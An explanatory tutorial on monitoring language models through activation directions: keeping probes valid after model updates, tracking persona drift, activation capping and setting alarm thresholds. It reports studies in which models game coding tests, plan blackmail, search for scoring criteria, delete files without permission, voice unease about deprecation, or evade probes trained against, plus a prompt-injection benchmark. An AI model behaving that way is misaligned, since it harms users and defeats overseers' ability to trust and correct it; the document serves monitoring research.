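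To check the "desperate" direction, a researcher could rebuild it from the same stories under each common persona and compute the cosine between each new direction and the original. This needs a baseline, because two directions built from separate small sets of stories differ even under one persona. The baseline can be the cosine between directions built from two halves of the default assistant's stories. If the cosine is 0.7 between personas and 0.72 between halves, the persona has little effect on the direction. If it is 0.7 between personas but 0.95 between halves, the persona matters, and the researcher should label a sample of conversations with that persona and measure precision and recall on them separately.

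## Rechecking a direction after the model is updated

A direction can stop working because the developer has changed the model, even if users write exactly as before. Developers may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples, or quantise it, which means storing its weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Either change can alter the activations that a given text produces. A direction is stale if such an update makes it measure its concept less well.

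### How a rotation makes a direction stale

Suppose that in the old model, the activations of desperate passages and other passages form two round clouds, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The other passages are centred on (0, 0) and the desperate ones on (3, 0), so the "desperate" direction is v = (1, 0). An alarm flags passages that score above 2 along v. This threshold is one standard deviation below the desperate average and two above the other average, so recall is 84% and the false positive rate is 2.3%.

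Fine-tuning then rotates all the activations by 60 degrees. The centre of the desperate passages moves to

(3 cos 60°, 3 sin 60°) = (1.5, 2.6)

The score along v uses only the first number, so the class averages are now only 1.5 apart on that score. The threshold of 2 is half a standard deviation above the desperate class's average, so recall falls to 31%. The class centres are still 3 apart when measured using both numbers, so a direction refitted on the new model, (0.5, 0.87), would separate the classes as well as v did before the update.

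The false positive rate stays at 2.3%, so the alarm rate barely changes for a concept as rare as desperation. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would bring recall back to 84% but would also raise the false positive rate to 31%.

### How often updates cause this

Duan (June 2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how routine updates to two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, affect linear probes. Duan trained probes for harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and "refusal-compliance", which separates unsafe requests from safe ones that look unsafe. Each probe read the last prompt token at one of six layers. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models, and measured AUROC again on the same held-out prompts.

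Five of the twelve updates were kinds of quantisation, three of them available only for Qwen. Three used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. These taught general instruction-following, safe refusals or the removal of personal information. Three more merged those added weights into the model. The last was QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantised model.

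| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the kind | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The 2,520 tests provide much less evidence than 2,520 independent tests would. They come from two models and a handful of fine-tuning runs, and each probe was trained five times on overlapping samples. Merged LoRA also failed on almost exactly the same probes as ordinary LoRA, so its results add little. Still, the gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models. Duan attributes this to quantisation being designed to keep the model's outputs the same, whereas fine-tuning can freely change its activations.

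The damage also depended on the concept. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 (a large drop) in 57% of the tests for personal information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal-compliance. Quantisation caused 16 of the 768 large drops, so at least 344 of the 420 fine-tuning tests for personal information (82%) had one. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates dealt directly with personal information. They account for 120 of the 420 tests, and at least 224 of the other 300 also had a large drop.

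The signal usually survived the update: in 42 tests, Duan trained new probes on the updated models, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. In a smaller check of 12 tests, probes applied to the model's replies lost 0.082 of AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes applied to the prompt, which is less reassuring for anyone monitoring the assistant's own behaviour.

### Which directions survive

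The same update can preserve some concept directions and replace others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. On six sets of true and false statements, a truth probe from the base model and one from the assistant differed by less than four percentage points in accuracy when classifying the assistant's activations.

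The refusal direction, by contrast, transferred poorly from the base model to the assistant. Removing the assistant's own refusal direction from its activations cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut them to 95%. Du and colleagues suggest that a model mostly learns about truth in its first stage of training and learns to refuse later. By that reasoning, the "desperate" direction should survive post-training fairly well, since base models are trained on a lot of text about desperate people.

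Exempting any concept from checking on these grounds would still be unwise. Refusal-compliance was the most stable concept in Duan's study, but *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports a worse result with prompts from the same dataset. After Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on refusals, ordinary probes lost an average of 0.05 to 0.08 AUROC. The results may differ partly because Duan reports medians, which a few badly affected layers barely change, and because the studies used different fine-tuning data.

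Light fine-tuning sometimes does little harm. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a tool for describing activations in words, trained on the original model, also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions, with a noticeable loss only for the largest model.

### Predicting which probes will fail

A team with hundreds of probes may not be able to recheck all of them at once. Duan tried to predict each probe's loss from facts available before the update, such as the layer, the kind of update, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the two classes' activations. For a family of updates left out of the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model left out of the training data, it was 0.67 compared with 0.64, a smaller improvement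 than the margin Duan had set in advance.

If a team could recheck only 30% of its probes, choosing them by predicted risk would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the simpler methods would. The predictions only help a team decide which probes to check first, and a low predicted risk isn't evidence that a probe still works.

### Realigning without labels

A stale direction can often be repaired with unlabelled text. The researcher runs the same passages through both models, which gives pairs of old and new activations, and finds the matrix A and vector b that minimise

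Σ ‖A h_new + b − h_old‖²

The old direction can then score the converted activations:

v·(A h_new + b) = (Aᵀv)·h_new + v·b

Realignment replaces the direction v with Aᵀv and adds a constant to every score. In the rotation example, A turns the activations back by 60 degrees, and Aᵀv is (0.5, 0.87), the same as the refitted direction.

Duan tried this kind of repair in 216 tests. In 105, the probe hadn't lost enough AUROC to need repair, and the other 111 all met the standard for success. That standard was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUROC or ended above 0.70. The typical results were much better. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. A map fitted to mismatched pairs of passages made the probes much worse.

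In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found the same pattern in small models. Probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a map fitted to about 7,000 pairs of activations fully restored it. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. The rest required stretching or skewing the activations in 16 to 64 dimensions, so real updates are more complex than the rotation example.

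Realignment can also erase a real change. The map makes the new activations resemble the old ones as closely as possible, so if an update has made the model represent more desperation on every text, b will absorb the increase and return the scores to their old level. Realignment is therefore safer for a direction that detects desperate users than for one that tracks the assistant's own state.

### Using angles instead of coordinates

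In October 2026, Bakker and Louizos proposed probes that are meant to need less repair. They choose a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, and describe each activation h by its angle to each anchor's activation aᵢ:

θᵢ = arccos( h·aᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖aᵢ‖) )

The probe reads this list of angles instead of the activation. For the test on model updates, the activations from six layers were first joined into one long vector. After the model was fine-tuned on refusals, these probes lost at most 0.012 AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B, while ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.081. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, these probes lost 0.033 to 0.042, while ordinary probes lost 0.080 to 0.098.

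Rotating the activations leaves angles unchanged only if the anchors rotate too. In these tests the anchors' activations still came from the old model, so rotation doesn't explain the results. Recomputing them with the updated model gave mixed results, and in one case increased the loss from 0.036 to 0.065. Using several layers may matter more. When applied to one layer at a time, the anchor method did worse than ordinary probes in all four fine-tuning tests on the 7B model. The researchers didn't report results for an ordinary probe that used all six layers, so it is unclear how much the angles themselves help.

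The method can also transfer a probe to a different model, but the transfer can fail without warning. Probes that predicted whether a model's solution to a maths problem would be correct had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.53 when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B. Probes trained on that model reached 0.79, so its activations did contain the relevant information. Only labelled examples from the new model could have revealed the failure.

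### Comparing old and new text on both models

When the average "desperate" score changes after an update, the cause may be the text, the model or both. To separate them, a team needs a copy of the old model and a frozen reference corpus, which is a fixed set of labelled passages saved with the exact template and scoring settings. After the update, the team collects new text and scores both the new text and the reference corpus with both models, using the same direction each time. The table gives invented shares of passages above the alarm threshold.

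| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| New text | 1.2% | 1.9% |

- **Old text, old model** is the baseline. Running it again should reproduce the saved scores. If it doesn't, someone has changed the scoring software or the template.
- **New text, old model** shows the effect of the text, here an increase of 0.2 percentage points. The checks for distribution shift apply to this part.
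- **Old text, new model** shows the effect of the update on text that hasn't changed, here 0.6 points.
- **New text, new model** is what the live monitor reports. It has risen by 0.9 points, which is 0.1 more than the two separate effects add up to, so the update affects the new text slightly more than the old.

Conversations collected after the update partly depend on it, because the new model wrote the assistant's replies and users may respond differently to a blunter assistant. Scoring only the first user message in each conversation avoids this problem. If the direction is meant to track the assistant's behaviour, both models can reply to the same saved prompts instead.

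#### What a changed score on the same text means

The rise from 1.0% to 1.6% has at least three possible explanations. The model may now represent more desperation when it processes the same passages. The model's direction for desperation may have moved, as in the rotation example, so the old direction no longer measures it accurately. Or the update may have added a constant offset to every activation.

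Such offsets are common after narrow fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text.

The average difference over the first five tokens was enough to reveal the topic of the fine-tuning. A model trained on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke with text about cake when the researchers added this difference to its activations. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect. The same kind of effect might give a model fine-tuned on debt-collection calls higher "desperate" scores even on recipes.

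The labels on the reference corpus help to separate the explanations. Because the passages haven't changed, their labels still apply, and the team can calculate recall and AUROC on the new model without any new reading. It can also rebuild the direction from the original stories:

- If AUROC has fallen and the rebuilt direction restores it, the direction has moved.
- If AUROC is unchanged but every kind of passage scores higher, including recipes, an offset is likely.
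- If mainly the desperate passages score higher, and the old and rebuilt directions are as close as two built from separate halves of the stories on one model, the new model probably represents desperation more strongly.

These checks work for desperation in the text, but they can't show whether the assistant itself has changed, because a label on a user's message doesn't determine how a model should respond to it. To find that out, the team has to compare the two models' replies or test both models with steering.

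### The emotion directions before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues faced this ambiguity when they applied the same emotion directions to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training. They gave both versions neutral questions and emotionally difficult prompts, and took readings at the colon before the reply, as with the twelve test messages. The two versions' readings correlated at 0.83 on the neutral questions and 0.67 on the difficult ones. After post-training, readings rose for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad", and fell for "playful", "exuberant", "spiteful", "enthusiastic" and "obstinate".

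The researchers interpret this as a shift towards quieter and less positive emotions. They say they assumed the directions had kept their meaning and didn't measure whether the directions had moved. They base this assumption on earlier observations that this model's representations were stable across post-training. The replies changed in a similar way. When asked about being deprecated, the base model wrote that it would accept the decision, while the post-trained model wrote of "something unsettling about obsolescence".

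The changes were also very similar on neutral and difficult prompts, with a correlation of 0.90. This fits a general change in the assistant's emotional tone, but an offset would produce it too. If post-training adds the same vector δ to every activation at the colon, then

v·(h + δ) − v·h = v·δ

and each emotion's dot product changes by the same amount on every prompt. The study used cosines, for which this is only approximately true. An offset is plausible at that position, because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that the effects of fine-tuning can appear at tokens that refer to the model itself, such as the assistant tag. Nor are "brooding", "gloomy" and "sad" three separate pieces of evidence, since directions for similar emotions tend to rise together.

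Finding an offset wouldn't prove the researchers wrong, because the offset could itself be how the model represents a gloomier assistant. They could rebuild the directions on both versions of the model to check whether the directions had moved. They could also add the offset δ to the base model's activations and see whether the replies become gloomier.

### When to re-extract, realign or retire a direction

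Any fine-tuning should trigger a check on the labelled reference corpus. After quantisation alone, a smaller spot check is usually enough.

| Result on the labelled corpus | What to do |
|---|---|
| AUROC unchanged, scores shifted | Keep the direction and set a new threshold |
| AUROC lower, but a rebuilt direction restores it | Re-extract the direction, or realign it if the original texts are gone |
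| AUROC lower, and a rebuilt direction doesn't help | Try other layers, then retire the direction |

Re-extraction is the better repair when the original texts are available. For "desperate", the team only has to run the saved stories through the new model, because the stories already have labels. This produces a new direction with its own errors and threshold, so it needs the same controls as the first one. Realignment is more useful for a probe trained on real conversations that the company has since had to delete, as long as the team can get the pairs of activations from other text. If the developer replaces the model with an unrelated one, the team should build and test the direction from the beginning.

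A probe is especially suspect after developers have used it as a training target. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models trained against a frozen probe moved their activations across its threshold but kept the unwanted behaviour.

Retiring a direction is appropriate when the information can no longer be read along any direction. Dingeto trained a small model with an extra objective that kept certain words easy to detect in its activations, then fine-tuned it without that objective. Newly trained probes had an AUROC of about 0.99 before the fine-tuning, 0.84 after 250 steps and 0.80 after 2,000, close to the 0.78 for a model that never had the extra objective. Since even new probes performed poorly, realigning the old ones couldn't have helped.

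## Following an assistant's behaviour through conversations

Once a direction has passed its checks on the current model, a team can use it to track the assistant's behaviour from one reply to the next. This is harder than finding desperate users, because the assistant's scores depend heavily on what the user asks for.

### From token scores to a record

The researcher scores only the tokens the assistant wrote and averages their scores within each turn, so a conversation with 15 replies becomes a series of 15 numbers. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning needs a separate score, because a problem may appear there and not in the reply.

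The numbers mean little without a baseline for the same kind of conversation. Suppose a direction measures how strongly the model is acting as the assistant, and two conversations score as follows (the figures are invented):

| Conversation | Score | Topic average | Standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a script | 7 | 10 | 1 | −3 |
| Talking about a divorce | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

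The divorce conversation has the lower score, but that score is typical for its topic, so the debugging conversation is the one to read. If scores usually fall as conversations go on, the baseline should also use scores from the same turn number.

A topic baseline can hide a problem, though. If the assistant behaves badly in most conversations about divorce, bad behaviour becomes the average for that topic and gets a z-score near 0. The baseline should therefore come from conversations that readers have judged acceptable, and the team should also keep the raw scores.

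Readers then get the conversations whose scores depart furthest from their baselines, mixed with ordinary ones on the same topics. Before seeing the scores, they mark the turn where the assistant's behaviour changed, if it did. The score could serve as an early warning if it tends to drop several turns before the marked turn, but if it drops only afterwards, reading the text would reveal the change sooner.

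### The Assistant Axis

The most detailed study of this kind appeared in January 2026. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built a direction for "acting as the assistant" in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each model, they:

1. Took 275 roles, from consultant and editor to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. Had the model answer 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role, and collected 1,200 more from the model in its normal character.
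3. Had a judge model sort the answers by whether the model fully adopted the role, partly adopted it or stayed itself, and discarded the last group.
4. Averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.

The axis is a difference-in-means direction:

v = μ(default assistant) − the average of μ(r) across the fully adopted roles r

Lu and colleagues also ran principal component analysis on the role vectors and found a similar direction. The first component placed evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The default assistant lay within 3% of one end of that range, but well inside the range on each of the next nine components. At the middle layer, the axis and the first component had a cosine above 0.71 in every model. The researchers recommend using the difference in means for other models, because the first component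 may not measure the same thing there.

Steering experiments gave some evidence that the axis has a causal effect on behaviour. Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to answer as if they were the person in their prompt. For example, Qwen steered this way introduced itself as a software developer called Alex Carter when it was told to act as a debugger and asked its name. Steering towards the assistant end led to fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a villainous role.

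The study also tested the components of the role vectors on real conversations, using 18,777 assistant responses sampled from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses. The differences between roles therefore also matter in ordinary chat, but these figures cover all the components together and don't measure how far real conversations move along the Assistant Axis itself.

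### Persona drift

Persona drift is an assistant's gradual move away from the character its developer intended. Researchers observed it in text before anyone measured it in activations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

To trace drift along the axis, Lu and colleagues had another language model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns each, and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. The assistant stayed in its usual range in coding and writing. In therapy and philosophy it moved well outside that range, with all three assistant models and all three simulated users.

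People checked the transcripts for naturalness, but Lu and colleagues say simulated conversations probably don't fully represent real ones, and that a study with human users would help confirm the drift.

At each turn, the researchers averaged over the conversations that had lasted that long, so the average can change just because some conversations have ended. Suppose half the conversations score 10 throughout and end at turn 8, while the others score 4 throughout and continue to turn 15. The average falls from 7 to 4 after turn 8, although no conversation's score has changed. Following the same set of conversations from start to finish avoids this problem.

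*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) selected 229 real conversations from WildChat in which unwanted behaviour was absent from the opening turn but appeared later. A researcher could use them to test whether the axis score falls before the behaviour first appears. These conversations have only two to five turns, so they can't show what happens in longer ones.

### What a low score can mean

Lu and colleagues tested how well the user's latest message predicts where the assistant's next reply falls on the axis. They turned about 15,000 messages per model into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and fitted a regression. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply.

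Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the score high. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience and requests to write in a particular voice lowered it, so a low score may just reflect the style of writing the user asked for.

The gap between the two R² figures may look like evidence that drift builds up inside the model, but a model with no such tendency could produce it. Suppose the score at turn t is the effect of the latest message plus noise:

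sₜ = mₜ + eₜ

Let m have a variance of 0.65 and e a variance of 0.35, so that the message explains 65% of the variance in position. Successive messages in a conversation resemble each other, so let their effects have a correlation of ρ, while the noise is independent from turn to turn. The share of the variance in sₜ − sₜ₋₁ that the latest message explains is

R² = 0.65(1 − ρ)² / (1.3(1 − ρ) + 0.7)

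This is 33% when ρ = 0 and 10% when ρ = 0.55. So an assistant that seems to drift could be responding afresh each time to a user whose messages are becoming more personal.

An example from Lu and colleagues fits this reading. Qwen's score dropped when it accepted the role of an information broker for insider trading, then returned to the normal range after several practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, whereas it had consistently complied before.

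A researcher can isolate the effect of the conversation's history by asking the same neutral question after 2 turns and after 14, then comparing the scores. *ContextEcho* (2026) makes a related comparison from text alone, testing models at different points in long coding sessions and comparing the results with a condition that uses filler instead. It found drift in these sessions, which suggests that 15 turns of simulated coding may be too few to reveal it.

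A low score also doesn't show which character has replaced the assistant. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, then followed each with 440 harmful requests, one at a time. The further the model was from the assistant end after the opening turn, the more harmful answers it tended to give (correlation 0.39 to 0.52), so position explains only 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

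A high score was more informative in this experiment, because models near the assistant end very rarely complied with harmful requests. But the experiment covered only harm that a user asks for, and a coding agent may delete the wrong files while staying in its normal character.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to intervene. Activation capping changes an activation only when its score along the axis falls below a minimum τ:

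h ← h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1. If v = (1, 0), τ = 2 and h = (0.5, 3), the score is 0.5 and the minimum is −1.5, so h becomes (2, 3). If h = (5, 3), the minimum is 0 and h stays the same. Ordinary steering would have changed h in both cases.

The researchers chose τ from the scores of 912,000 answers the models gave in their normal character or in other roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the middle to late layers.

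These settings cut harmful answers to 1,100 role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the reduction as roughly 50%. The jailbreaks had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave success rates of 26% to 35%. The researchers chose the settings based on results from these same tests, so the reduction may be smaller on new jailbreaks.

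Capping may change more of the assistant's ordinary behaviour than its description suggests. Anthropic says in its summary that capping intervenes only when activations leave the normal range, but the threshold given in the paper is close to the assistant's average score. If the assistant's scores are spread evenly around that average, about half of its ordinary answers fall below the threshold.

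That percentile is also puzzling because the default assistant should score higher than most of the roles, which would put its average well above the 25th percentile of a sample that includes them. Anyone copying the method should set τ from the default assistant's own scores and check how many of its ordinary tokens the cap would change.

Lu and colleagues replayed several troubling conversations with capping switched on. In one, Llama had gradually presented itself as a distressed user's companion and then encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. The capped model responded to the signs of distress by suggesting contact with other people. The replays used the original user messages, so they don't show how a person would have responded to the capped model's answers.

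A team that caps and monitors a model should record each score before applying the cap. After capping, no score at that layer can fall below τ, so the assistant would appear stable in the record whatever the user did.

### Emotion readings on the assistant's turns

The Assistant Axis measures a general manner, so an average over a whole reply suits it. Readings on emotion directions can change from one moment to the next. Sofroniew and colleagues measured them on transcripts from more than 6,000 evaluation scenarios, ranked the transcripts by the average reading on the assistant's tokens, and read the top 50 for each emotion. When a user asked about an attached contract that wasn't there, the "surprised" reading jumped as the assistant noted in its reasoning that the file was missing. In a coding task with an impossible speed requirement, the "desperate" reading rose with each failed attempt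 and fell after the assistant used a trick to pass the tests.

A high reading on a direction such as "angry" can accompany good behaviour. The "angry" direction was active while the assistant considered, and then refused, a request to increase gambling among young people on low incomes. It was also active on refusals of harmful requests in transcripts from the model's training. If "angry" readings double in a month, the assistant may be refusing twice as many requests.

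Because these readings follow the emotion relevant at each token, they don't record a lasting state of the assistant. In one blackmail transcript, the "desperate" reading was high while the assistant planned its threat. It dropped when the assistant then answered an email praising its work, so a monitor that checked only this final reply would have found nothing unusual.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for directions that represent only the assistant's emotions. Using dialogues in which each speaker felt a different emotion, they found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly at right angles to the first, for the other speaker's. Both sets stayed much the same when "Human" and "Assistant" became "Person 1" and "Person 2", which suggests that neither is specific to the assistant. A researcher therefore has to use the turn to work out whose emotion a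 reading reflects, and an assistant writing dialogue for a desperate character may still score high on desperation.

The model can still carry emotional context forward. When a user mentioned an anniversary party, the "happy" reading just before the reply was much higher if the user had first described the marriage as going well rather than badly. The researchers suggest that the model may retrieve such information from earlier tokens when needed. Their methods could also have missed a lasting state stored in some other form.

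For the "desperate" direction, recording where each peak occurs and how long it lasts is therefore better than averaging over the whole conversation. If the direction peaks in 4 of 20 replies, the record supports the claim that desperation was relevant to those four, but not that the assistant was desperate for all 20 turns.

One shortcut is to take a single reading at the colon before the reply. Across eight test prompts, emotion readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the average over the first 20 tokens of the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. Twenty tokens is only about a sentence, and a single early reading would miss a change halfway through a long answer.

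### What laboratories have disclosed

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring their directions during live use and running extra checks when the desperation or anger direction is strongly active. Anthropic's published measurements from 2026 include training transcripts and sessions with its own staff. Google runs probes on live Gemini traffic, but uses them to detect misuse by users rather than changes in the assistant.

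Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report published with the model in April 2026, describes how the company monitored the model during training. Anthropic chose sparse autoencoder directions for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress, then regularly sampled training transcripts. It flagged a transcript if the highest activation of a direction reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude-based system grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Staff then read the most worrying groups.

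In one episode found through this process, the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score while a "strategic manipulation" direction was active. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a direction for guilt and shame was active. Anthropic's account doesn't include the share of flagged transcripts that turned out to be concerning, so readers can't estimate the process's precision from it. Anthropic says it never used these activations directly as a training signal, which matters because training against a probe can make the probe unreliable.

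The same system card comes closest to the topic baseline described above. Anthropic took internal sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, in which an earlier version of the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. It compared the activations just before these actions with those from similar sessions in which the model stopped to think. Before destructive actions, activation was higher on average along directions for pleasant emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", and lower along directions for unpleasant emotions and careful thinking. Steering towards pleasant emotions also made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, which is consistent with this comparison.

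Based on the blackmail experiment, a team would expect the opposite. An alarm triggered by high "desperate" readings could miss these destructive sessions, because readings for negative emotions were lower than usual before the damage.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) compares activations on tests with activations in real use. The company sampled 300 assistant tokens from each transcript and scored them on three directions related to being tested or watched. It calculated how often a transcript from a safety test scored higher than one from a real internal coding session. The directions were best at separating real sessions from invented scenarios with simulated tools, but couldn't separate them from tests built out of real sessions.

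The comparison also showed that real transcripts written by another model scored higher on these directions than real sessions written by Sonnet 5. When Anthropic asked Sonnet 5 how likely each transcript was to be a test, the order reversed. A team that runs old chat logs through a new model may therefore see scores change only because a different model wrote the logs.

Anthropic calls these internal sessions its best available set of real usage, but notes that they contain signs of being internal, which may make the model more suspicious. Its staff also use the assistant mostly for work, so these sessions provide little information about therapy-like conversations, where Lu and colleagues found the most drift.

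### Who may read the flagged conversations

The conversations that a "desperate" or persona-drift monitor selects are likely to be among the most private a company holds, but someone still has to read some of them to find out what caused the scores.

Customers have to allow 30 days of data retention to use Claude Fable 5, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days, readers have to label them before then. Permission to store a conversation also isn't necessarily permission for staff to read it.

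People see fewer conversations if these are first screened by software, as Anthropic did with its training transcripts. People still have to check a sample of the results, using conversations from users who have agreed to this. These users may differ from the rest, and the team can get some idea of how much by comparing the two groups' scores without reading anyone's conversations. The scores also need protection, because a high "desperate" score linked to a user's account is a guess about that person's state of mind.

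Publishing research on real conversations requires further restraint. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) uses WildChat, which is already public and has had personal information removed. Even so, the plan is to release only conversation identifiers, labels, simulated turns, prompts and code, and the paper paraphrases the one real conversation it shows. Other researchers can look up the originals and check the labels without the paper spreading the text further.

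A team that deletes conversations but keeps their scores can still plot last year's trend, but it can't rescore the conversations after a model update or ask a second reader about a disputed label. The frozen reference corpus therefore has to come from public logs or from users who have agreed to long-term storage.

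## Setting alarm thresholds

A direction that ranks conversations well may still have no useful alarm threshold. Suppose 8% of ordinary conversations score above every desperate conversation, and the other 92% score below every desperate one. The AUROC is 0.92, because a random desperate conversation outscores a random ordinary one 92% of the time. But if a team can accept false alarms on only 5% of ordinary conversations, it has to set the threshold above every desperate conversation's score, so the alarm misses all of them.

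### A good ranking that made a poor alarm

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a real example much like this one. Gao used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the results an AI agent gets from its tools. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B attempted each case ten times. Monitors predicted whether the agent would carry out the hidden instructions, using readings taken after it received them but before it acted on them.

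In 38 of the test cases, the agent carried out the instructions at least once. A monitor that averaged activations over the whole request separated unsafe attempts from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.922. Gao had used other cases to set the monitor's threshold, allowing false alarms in at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the monitor detected none of the 38. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as high as about 9%, which would still be far too low.

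Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced about twice that rate. A monitor that read only the last token's activation raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7%), and one that combined activations with text did so in 15 (20.0%). A text-only monitor also reached 20.0%, so using activations did not cause the excess.

Gao decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 unsafe cases. The test had fewer, so Gao labels the data insufficient. The test also covers only one small model and one kind of attack. It is a clear example of an alarm that is useless despite a high AUROC, but it can't show how common such cases are.

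Activations did help in two of Gao's other tests. One used high-stakes and low-stakes messages from the study by McKenzie and colleagues. The other involved predicting, before Llama-3.2-3B began its reply, whether it would refuse a request.

| Test | Monitor | AUROC | Recall at 5% limit | Recall at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | Text only | 0.940 | 38% | 67% |
| High-stakes messages | Text and activations | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
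| Refusals | Text only | 0.899 | 61% | 74% |
| Refusals | Text and activations | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |

At the 5% false-alarm limit, adding activations raised recall by 26 percentage points for high-stakes messages (95% interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points for refusals (8 to 14). The gains were smaller at the 10% limit, where the gain for high-stakes messages could be due to chance. The combined monitors kept false alarms within both limits but fell short of Gao's target of 80% recall.

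AUROC can be a poor guide to how well an alarm will work. In the high-stakes result, adding activations raised AUROC by less than 0.02 but raised recall at the 5% false alarm limit by more than two-thirds. When Gao retrained the refusal monitor to concentrate on false alarm rates up to 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, even though its recall at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%. A similar attempt for the 5% limit cut recall from 72% to 57%, so this kind of training isn't a dependable fix. It is safer to choose between directions by comparing their recall at the false alarm rate the team intends to use.

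### What counts as one alarm

A monitor that checks every reply has many chances to raise a false alarm in one conversation. If each check has a false alarm rate of p, and the n checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% for five checks, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. To keep that chance at 5% for a ten-reply conversation with one check per reply, each check would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5%.

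Checks on the same conversation are rarely independent, so a team can't calculate how many conversations will trigger an alarm from the false alarm rate per reply. If that rate is 5%, the share of ten-reply conversations with at least one false alarm can be anywhere from 5%, when the same conversations trigger every check, to 50%, when every false alarm falls in a different conversation.

False alarms should be measured per conversation. For the "desperate" direction, the researcher can take the highest reply score in each ordinary conversation and set the threshold using those maximums. These conversations need to be about as long as the ones in deployment, because longer conversations have more chances of a high score.

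The right unit for counting alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person reads the whole conversation, two alarms in it take little more time to review than one, so it makes sense to count conversations. If an agent may retry a task several times, Gao recommends deciding beforehand whether to count tasks or attempts. In the AgentDojo test, the text-only monitor detected 2 of 38 unsafe cases at the 5% limit when each case contained ten attempts. When Gao recalculated using only the first attempt, the monitor detected 5 of 14. One likely reason for the difference is that the highest score among several safe attempts tends to be higher than a single score, which raises the threshold.

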